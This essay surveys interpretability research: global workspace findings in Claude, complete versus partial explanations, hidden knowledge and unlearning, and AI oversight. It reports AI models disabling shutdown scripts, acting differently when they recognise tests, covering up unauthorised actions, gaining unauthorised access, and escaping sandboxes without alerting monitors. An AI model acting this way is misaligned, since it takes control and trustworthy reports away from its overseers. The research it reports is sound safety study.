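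Control over training may matter even more. Allen-Zhu and Li chose which facts their models were trained on and how often each appeared, and Elhelo and colleagues followed one model through its training. Méloux and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones. Neuroscientists can't make that comparison because they have no version of a brain that never learned anything.

Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, and few researchers could afford to retrain a large model to test an idea. Neuroscientists also saw early on that even full access to a network would leave a conceptual problem. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know all the connections, activity, learning rules and training examples, and asks what it would mean to understand them. *Mechanistic Indicators*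 still describes interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with many interesting results but little agreement on how they fit together.

### Does Claude have a global workspace?

The most prominent recent use of the brain analogy is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in July 2026. Global workspace theory holds that the brain consists largely of specialised processors that work in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited room that many of these processors can read. People can then talk about the information, reason with it and hold it in mind. The team looked for a similar workspace in Claude and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

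Researchers first tested what Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report, using the J-lens, which shows the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to say. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. After they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

A J-lens direction is bound to have some effect on what the model says, because the team chose it for that. To find out whether these directions were special, they split the model's full representation of a concept in two. One part was a combination of a few J-lens directions and contained only 6–7% of the variation. The other part contained the rest. They swapped each part for its counterpart from another concept, at equal strength:

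- Swapping the J-lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials.
- Swapping the rest did so in 5%, and in none when the team also held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values.

The team used a similar split to test reasoning, rather than report, on two-step factual questions. Swapping the J-lens part of the model's representation of the unspoken middle step changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the team held the J-lens directions fixed, so most of it also depended on those directions.

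The next experiments compared tasks that need the same information. Claude read a Spanish passage, and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-lens directions. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Likewise, the model could break lines at the right width while the J-lens showed no numbers. The numbers appeared only when a question required the length of a line, and changing them altered the answer but didn't move the line breaks.

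This set of reportable representations never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in activations, so most of the model's processing lies outside it. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but many overlap in meaning. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were detectable at any point, and only one or two in a single layer.

The paper counts one-step factual recall among the tasks that seem to work without the workspace, although the large fall in TriviaQA scores after ablation complicates this. A model's own account of such processing may not be reliable. Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

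### Do the terms claim too much?

Before publication, Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) calls the finding a landmark but also lists important differences between the model and the brain. Loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the human workspace, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons, but J-lens directions use the same units as the model's other representations. Claude also has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its long-term connections.

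Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence of *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. In response, the Anthropic team fed Claude blends of two country names. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of a workspace with limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of people.

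Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims that a reader might take from the phrase "global workspace":

1. Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
2. Those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects.
3. The stream also has the structure that the theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

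They find strong evidence for the first claim, suggestive evidence for the second, and no demonstration of the modules in the third. One reason they give is that the J-lens picks out directions that affect later words, so one would expect those directions to have wide influence even if they had little else in common. They think many readers will take the term to mean that the paper has confirmed a single mechanism, though they don't object to the term.

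Others worry more about the publicity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, opens by contrasting conscious thoughts with the unconscious control of posture and breathing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, takes a somewhat weary tone toward the headlines about mind reading and consciousness, since earlier work had already traced hidden reasoning steps in Claude.

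Neel Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but considers the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting part of the paper. His team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B succeeded on the multilingual tests but failed on those with poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions, in which case changing "France" may partly change "Paris" directly. Until someone tests harder questions on Qwen, these results are poor evidence that the model computes the country first.

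## Should research aim for complete explanations or useful partial ones?

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to aim for complete explanations of neural networks, but both now prioritize work that could be useful sooner. Other researchers still defend the larger goal, and some critics think it was a mistake from the start. These groups disagree partly about what is possible and partly about what to work on over the next few years, and the two questions are easy to confuse.

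### What the optimists forecast

The best-known forecast comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he bet strongly that researchers would have an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a checkup that would probably catch a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

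A checkup of a model doesn't need a full explanation, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain stores memories. But Amodei also hopes that looking inside a model might show what dangerous knowledge it has, and that comes close to needing a full explanation. Finding some dangerous facts would be useful, but showing that there are no others would take something like a complete inventory. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic had found just over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet.

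In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the host introduces Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, as predicting that "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028". Ho says researchers can already explain some percentage of a network by reconstructing it from the concepts they extract, and can work on raising that percentage.

That percentage could be very high even if the reconstruction left out most of the model's knowledge. A fact about one small coffee shop affects the activations only on the rare texts that mention it, so a reconstruction could capture 99% of the variation and still miss that fact. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* is more cautious than the podcast. It calls the timeline uncertain and says nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers could ultimately explain.

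### Gao's case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the sparse models, gives his personal views in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to looking for a fault in a program by making it print a few values at a time. Each test reveals a little, and the resulting picture may be misleading. He compares fuller understanding to a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

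Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. People sometimes fix software by changing settings until it works, without finding out what was wrong, so they don't know when it will break again. Gao thinks many practical safety methods are like this. If researchers knew why a method worked, they would have a better chance of knowing when it was about to fail.

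Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. One test replaces a model's activations with activations simulated from the explanations and checks whether the model still performs as well. By his account, the strictest tests anyone has devised give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker ones. Tigges and colleagues' later simulation test was one of these, because it replaced neurons one at a time. Gao takes the zeros as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, but a test on which everything scores zero can't distinguish a method that is nearly right from one that is badly wrong. Researchers also have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, Gao admits, if their results will look no more impressive than older ones.

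Gao cites a comparison of circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they did not explain the MLP layers. In OpenAI's sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons are enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison isn't quite fair, since OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable. Gao hopes to build a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2. He concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but argues that it is worth pursuing because success would be very valuable.

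### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. They now start with a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). They then choose a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for the problem that they can test on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

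One of their examples concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and its instructions said that a shutdown would happen before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

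Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour a model's developers don't want, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%.

The DeepMind team argues that successes like these came from very incomplete understanding. They suspect that a network has some readable structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have made little progress on. They are willing to leave the tail unexplained. That may be sensible when studying why a model resists shutdown, but most of what needs explaining about stored knowledge could be in the tail.

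Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand networks' mechanisms. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with newer research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey points to recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking". Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

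Those are reasons to do something else first, and they would hold even if a full explanation were certain to arrive in twenty years. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with enough time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing them. But both teams know these methods well and would probably have carried on if they had thought they were close. Their decisions are therefore fairly good evidence that a full explanation won't come soon, though they are poor evidence that it is impossible.

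### Do practical tasks reward understanding?

Whether research should aim for complete explanations or useful partial ones depends on the task. The team's explanation that Gemini resisted shutdown because it was confused implied that clearer instructions would stop the behaviour, and they did. However, the explanation didn't hold for every model. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

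The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result shows control more than understanding. The DeepMind team notes that the subtracted direction could also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the intervention might have caused the 8% instead of uncovering it. They don't think this happened, but the only way to be sure is to find out what the direction represents, which can't be determined from a good score on the task.

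ROME's success at changing a model's answers turned out to be poor evidence of where the model had stored the facts. A task that only requires deleting a fact would have a similar weakness, because a method could pass by hiding the fact from direct questions.

A better task would be to delete a fact from the model and then predict, before testing, which other questions it will now get wrong, including reversed questions, multiple-choice questions and questions that need a second fact. Doing well would be hard without knowing something about how the model stores the fact. The DeepMind team would accept such a task, since they say a proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. They also warn against relying too much on any single task. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and miss real deception.

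One reader objected to the DeepMind post's whole approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and would have been even less able to if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the big breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to support. But they think researchers already favour such work more than its results justify, because researchers enjoy it. The team advises checking after about two weeks whether a line of work shows any sign of succeeding.

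A reader of Gao's post warned that if developers use a warning sign in a model's activations to correct the model, they may teach it to misbehave without producing the sign. The reader hopes that a deeper explanation would let developers correct the cause of the misbehavior instead. This problem matters less for stored facts, because a model has no obvious reason to conceal them unless its training has taught it to.

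### Does complexity rule out a full explanation?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that researchers who seek complete explanations misunderstand what kind of thing a neural network is. Hendrycks and Hiscott see it as a complex system, with a huge number of parts and many weak interactions, and scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, predict the weather without tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to change a model's behaviour, an approach they call representation engineering.

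Their most precise argument is about length. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They are surely right, since a kilobyte has room for the birthdays of only about 500 random people. But this rules out only a short explanation of everything a model knows, and none of Gao's tests requires an explanation to be that short.

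Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a short explanation existed, the model itself could probably be much simpler. Sometimes it could, as with addition modulo 113, where a one-line formula does the same job as a network with about 226,000 parameters. Training isn't a search for the shortest program, so a model's size is only a rough guide to how long its explanation has to be.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up by saying that we know more than we can tell. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. If people can't explain their own decisions, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of an AI's. But one of Polanyi's own examples suggests that an observer can sometimes explain a skill when the person using it can't. Cyclists stay upright by turning the handlebars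 towards the side on which they are falling. Most cyclists couldn't state this rule, but someone who studies bicycles can. Interpretability researchers are in the same position as the person studying bicycles, since they don't have to rely on the model's description of itself.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument about exceptions. A summary drops rare cases, which is often where the risks are, and with arbitrary facts nearly everything is a rare case. But this is a reason to want more detail, and it counts at least as heavily against their own alternative. A broad pattern of activity for honesty, for example, tells us even less about a particular founding year than a list of neurons would.

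### What slow progress shows

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. In 2021, researchers reported that a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of texts. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want to scale it down.

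That record would show that full explanation is impossible only if there were some reason why other methods will fail too. One of the better candidates is the error that Engels and colleagues found in larger and larger dictionaries, but it concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers who read neurons directly don't use. Few people have tried, either. Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for reverse engineering. In an older debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic thought that existing work explained little of models' performance, but added that "it's hard to be very confident that a new field won't work".

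Chris Potts, who later dismissed Cammarata's essay as a hunch, is more hopeful about the field as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) points out that neural networks were once considered a dead end too, though his list of vindicated fields omits those that failed. He also argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists aren't discouraged. But people built only the training procedure, which then produced the weights. The comparison with biology may even favour the pragmatists, since medicine has cured many diseases without a complete account of any human cell.

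Potts also answers an objection based on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts replies that interpretability needn't produce hand-crafted systems. Researchers studied how transformers represent the position of each word, found the limits of the original design, and developed better designs that helped models handle much longer texts. This is a good example of analysis improving a model, though Potts counts almost any careful study of how networks learn as interpretability, which makes successes easier to find.

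Potts concedes most on safety. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term. The investigations Lindsey describes suggest that interpretability has since become more useful for safety, but as evidence about particular incidents rather than as a complete account of a model.

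### Explanations that only a machine can hold

Most of these forecasts depend on how much of the work AI can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, as AI systems take on more of the development. Interpretability could speed up in the same way. AI agents already describe individual neurons, but they have done much less to explain how thousands of parts combine to produce an answer.

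Extra labour alone won't close that gap. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 40 billion pairs of neurons might interact on each token. If 10,000 agents each checked one pair per second, they would need nearly seven weeks for a single token. Agents would have to find ways of explaining many connections at once, which human researchers are also seeking. The agents might well find them sooner than humans would, but nobody can predict when from how fast they describe neurons.

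A complete explanation of a model might be far too long for anyone to read. A reader of Gao's post argued that no person could ever hold all the detail in an advanced model, because the model has absorbed so much from the world. A weaker standard would require only that a person could answer any particular question after looking up the relevant part. The reader replied that a perfect answer also requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it, so the person would still have to account for the rest of the model.

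An account of how a model stores facts could resemble the proof of the four colour theorem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. People can understand why checking those cases proves the theorem, even though hardly anyone would want to go through them all. Similarly, people could understand a model's storage scheme while only software reads the catalogue of stored facts. This would lose very little insight for arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, because there is nothing to understand beyond what the fact is and where the model stores it.

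It would be different if people couldn't understand the scheme either. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but someone knows each part. If only machines understood the scheme, people could still ask which weights to change to remove a fact, and might get the right answer, but they would lack what Gao wants, which is knowledge they can apply to the next kind of AI. It seems fair to say that people have an explanation when someone understands each part, but it is less clear that they have one when only machines do.

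Both complete and partial explanations have to be trustworthy. If the only evidence that an explanation is complete is another language model's output, researchers are relying on a second model they can't explain. Gross and colleagues' proofs suggest a way to avoid this, because a simple program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it, but their networks had only about 8,300 parameters. For a large model, people could pick interventions at random and compare the explanation's predictions with what happens. That would catch common errors, but if the explanation were wrong about one intervention in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random interventions would have only about a 1% chance of finding a mistake.

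## What does it mean for deployment that a model is unexplained?

Companies already sell language models whose stored knowledge nobody can explain or even list. They rely on tests, which measure fairly well how often a model answers a certain kind of question correctly. Tests are much worse at showing that a piece of information is absent from a model, which matters if that information is a private address or a recipe for a toxin.

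### A thousand wrong answers

Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe found facts that models didn't state, asked three models about 1,700 questions, such as who had written a book or whom someone had married. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong. For some of these questions the probe still ranked the right answer first, although most testers would have concluded that the model didn't know it.

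When they let the probe choose among a model's answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's usual answer. They estimate that a further 40% was out of reach because the model never produced the right answer. They also point out that hidden knowledge is a safety problem because it might surface unexpectedly and reveal something sensitive.

A small hint can be enough to bring out a stored fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives the model only the first token of the right answer and checks whether it can supply the rest. Because the hint might give the answer away, the test is repeated with wrong first tokens that are equally likely and suit the same type of answer. The test doesn't require access to activations, but the tester has to know the answer already, so it can confirm a suspicion about one fact but can't produce a list of the facts a model stores.

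Calderon and colleagues found that the best models store obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, within a few percentage points, but are often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. Most facts about private individuals are obscure, so a few direct questions will tend to understate how many of these facts a model stores.

Other studies suggest caution about reading knowledge from activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared two classifiers that predict whether a model will answer correctly, one using the model's own activations and the other using a different model's. Across five datasets, the model's own activations gave almost no advantage over a strong outside model's, probably because models tend to find the same questions hard. On questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations gave an advantage for facts, but not for mathematics. Models therefore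 seem to have some private information about whether their factual answers are correct, but a simple comparison can't show how much.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it says is true. Suppose a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it strongly associates with him. By their account, this mistake would produce activations much like those of correct recall. A catalogue of the model's knowledge made with probes could therefore contain many confident errors.

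Even a perfect catalogue of stored facts would not cover all the information a model can provide. Calderon and colleagues found that models couldn't recall some facts directly but could produce them after reasoning in writing, perhaps by combining other facts. Someone worried about dangerous knowledge would need to know what the model can infer as well as what it stores.

### Forgetting and hiding

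*Unlearning* means changing a trained model to remove certain knowledge. A company might want to remove a person's private details or information that would help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted text would be more thorough but far more expensive.

The benchmark *K-Bench* (2026) divides unlearning methods into those that change the model's weights and those that intervene while the model runs without changing them, for example by altering its activations or filtering its output. The second group harms the model's other abilities less, but the knowledge may still be in the model.

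Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. A common method, gradient difference, runs training backwards on the unwanted facts while training normally on other text:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

Minimising this loss makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the procedure gives to preserving everything else. The loss can fall because the model no longer stores the facts or because it has learned not to output them, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

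Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference precisely. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, the final weights should give no clue to which year is right. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal then requires

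$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test:

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Train the model again on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Training a model on the year of one event can't teach it the year of another. If a model trained on four-fifths of a set of questions about dates gets the last fifth right, those answers must already have been in its weights, and the new training only removed a tendency not to give them.

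The study tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It counted only cases where unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. After the extra training, accuracy on facts left out of that training was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training.

That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model gets 80% of four-option questions right, 88% of that is about 70%, but random guessing would get 25%. Correcting for guessing lowers the recovery to roughly 83%. Most of the knowledge had still clearly been hidden.

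Unlearning looked more robust when Deeb and Roger removed facts they had recently taught the model, such as the birth years of invented people. Many evaluations use such facts because they are easy to control, so these evaluations may make a method look safer than it is.

Later work, including Shone and Dunlap's study of individual neurons, has found the same weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that even harmless training on an unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three models because most benchmarks consist mainly of direct questions. Multi-step questions can still draw out removed knowledge, and further training can restore part of it. One would expect both problems if models have several routes to a fact.

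How much it matters that a model is unexplained depends on who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the answers and block users who keep trying to get round the filter. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and the company can't take them back.

Leaving dangerous text out of training offers better protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of later training on that subject and did no worse on other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering is attractive at the moment because it doesn't require an explanation of how models store facts, but it only helps if developers know what to leave out before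 training begins.

### What a good score covers

Suppose a hospital asks a model 300 questions about drug interactions and finds no mistakes. The hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but only for questions drawn in the same way as the 300. If all 300 had the form "Does drug A interact with drug B?", the result is little evidence that the model will notice the same interaction in a patient's long list of medicines.

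Elhelo and colleagues found that models seem to use largely separate parts for different question formats, so the hospital would have to test the model in the format doctors will use. An explanation of how the model gets from a patient's notes to the interaction could reduce the number of tests, but nobody has one.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Some researchers conclude that people shouldn't use unexplained models for important decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

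Rudin first argues against explanations added afterwards, usually by fitting a simpler model to the black box's decisions. A simple model that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If it agrees only 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which people those are.

The second argument is that black boxes are often unnecessary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, can take more than 130 inputs. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts arrest within two years if any of these is true:

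- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences;
- the person has more than three previous offences.

A short rule list based on age, sex and prior offences is about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that the list uses age and sex and object to that, and a defendant can check whether the court counted the offences correctly. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

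In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model used rules that people could read, and it had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients could have died. The most accurate model was a neural network. It had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could confirm this by inspecting it, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

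Rudin's proposal applies less easily to language models. For a table of ages and previous offences, researchers can often find a readable model that does as well as an unexplained one. No readable model can answer general questions as well as a leading language model, and OpenAI's sparse models fall far short. The proposal would still rule out many uses of language models, such as deciding who gets a loan, for which simpler models exist.

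### London's reply from medicine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London responds to demands for explanation by comparing AI systems to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs work. London thinks people should judge AI systems the same way, by testing them carefully for a particular use and then restricting them to that use.

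Medicine also gives a reason not to rely on a plausible explanation without testing outcomes. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were linked to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial found that patients who took either of two such drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo.

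The pneumonia case doesn't refute London, because the model's predictions were checked against old records rather than tested in a trial. A trial that let the model influence treatment and then counted deaths would have exposed the asthma rule, but patients would have died in the process. Someone who could read the rule would have caught it without putting patients at risk.

A more serious objection is that trials rely on stable behaviour and familiar conditions. A company may update its model every few months, whereas a lithium tablet stays the same from year to year. Conditions also change. When University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis-prediction program on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of the cases, far more than its developer's figures had indicated. Unlike a drug, a model can also recognise that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet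 4.5 often did, and it misbehaved more when researchers suppressed that recognition.

London could answer that hospitals should repeat the test after every update and in every new setting. That is reasonable for a program that does one job, but hardly possible for a general chatbot, which people use for thousands of purposes that nobody has listed. Such a chatbot meets neither standard, because it has no readable equivalent to replace it and nobody has run anything like a trial for most of its uses.

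Amodei observes that opacity already keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical settings, where a few mistakes could do great harm. This caution seems sensible given the present evidence, and it means better explanations could have commercial value as well as make models safer.

### Internal evidence in release decisions

Companies often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Some of Anthropic's recent cards include evidence from activations, such as the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. Those experiments gave Anthropic a reason to trust the model's good behaviour in tests a little less, but Anthropic still released it.

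The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes rare cases in which earlier versions took actions they weren't allowed to take and tried to cover them up. Features related to concealment were active at the time, which made an innocent mistake less likely. This internal evidence helped people interpret behaviour they could already see. Anthropic restricted the model's release mainly because ordinary tests had shown that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

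Failing to find a mechanism inside a model is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend stating how much was searched, for instance that no such circuit appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. This wording is honest but may not do much to reassure a company deciding whether to release a model.

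In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda explains why he no longer thinks interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The original argument was that an advanced AI could easily fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests are weak but thinks interpretability has equally basic weaknesses. Its tools make errors, and researchers can't easily prove that something is absent from a model. "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" he asks, and wonders whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%.

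One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. This would also solve the problem of unlearning, since a model rebuilt from explained parts would contain only knowledge that someone had examined. But sceptics in the discussion doubted that explanations built from SAE features are as complete as they look, because the exact activation values may carry information that the features' descriptions leave out. Another commenter estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20–50% of even the small parts of a model that they cover.

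Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability alongside other methods. If a behavioural test misses 10% of deceptive models and an internal test misses 20%, together they would miss 2%, provided their failures are unrelated. If the internal test misses every model that the behavioural test misses, it adds nothing. An internal test is therefore most useful when it catches models that a company's existing tests miss. But Barez and colleagues report that when AI agents audited models, tools for reading activations gave them no clear advantage over questioning the models.

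A University of Oxford summary of the survey, *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026), likewise says that understanding how models work doesn't solve AI safety on its own.

### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker check

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use this text to check what a model is doing. It can show which facts the model is using, though it doesn't explain how the parameters store them. Reading it takes no special tools.

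The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on December 2 that such checks are losing some of their value. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked several properties that make models possible to monitor and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The main figures appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study:

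| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the estimated time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a weak simulated sandbox that succeeded without alerting a monitor | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The first result matters most for stored knowledge. If a model can do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything down, it can recall and combine many facts that never appear in its written reasoning. The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, this doesn't show how often they leave things out in normal use.

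The second result concerns escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps.

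AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight serves to investigate incidents afterwards as well as to stop an agent in time. O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) is also concerned with accountability. It cites recent cases, such as OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to the AI platform Hugging Face, and argues that companies must not give up the ability to scrutinise AI in order to make it more capable.

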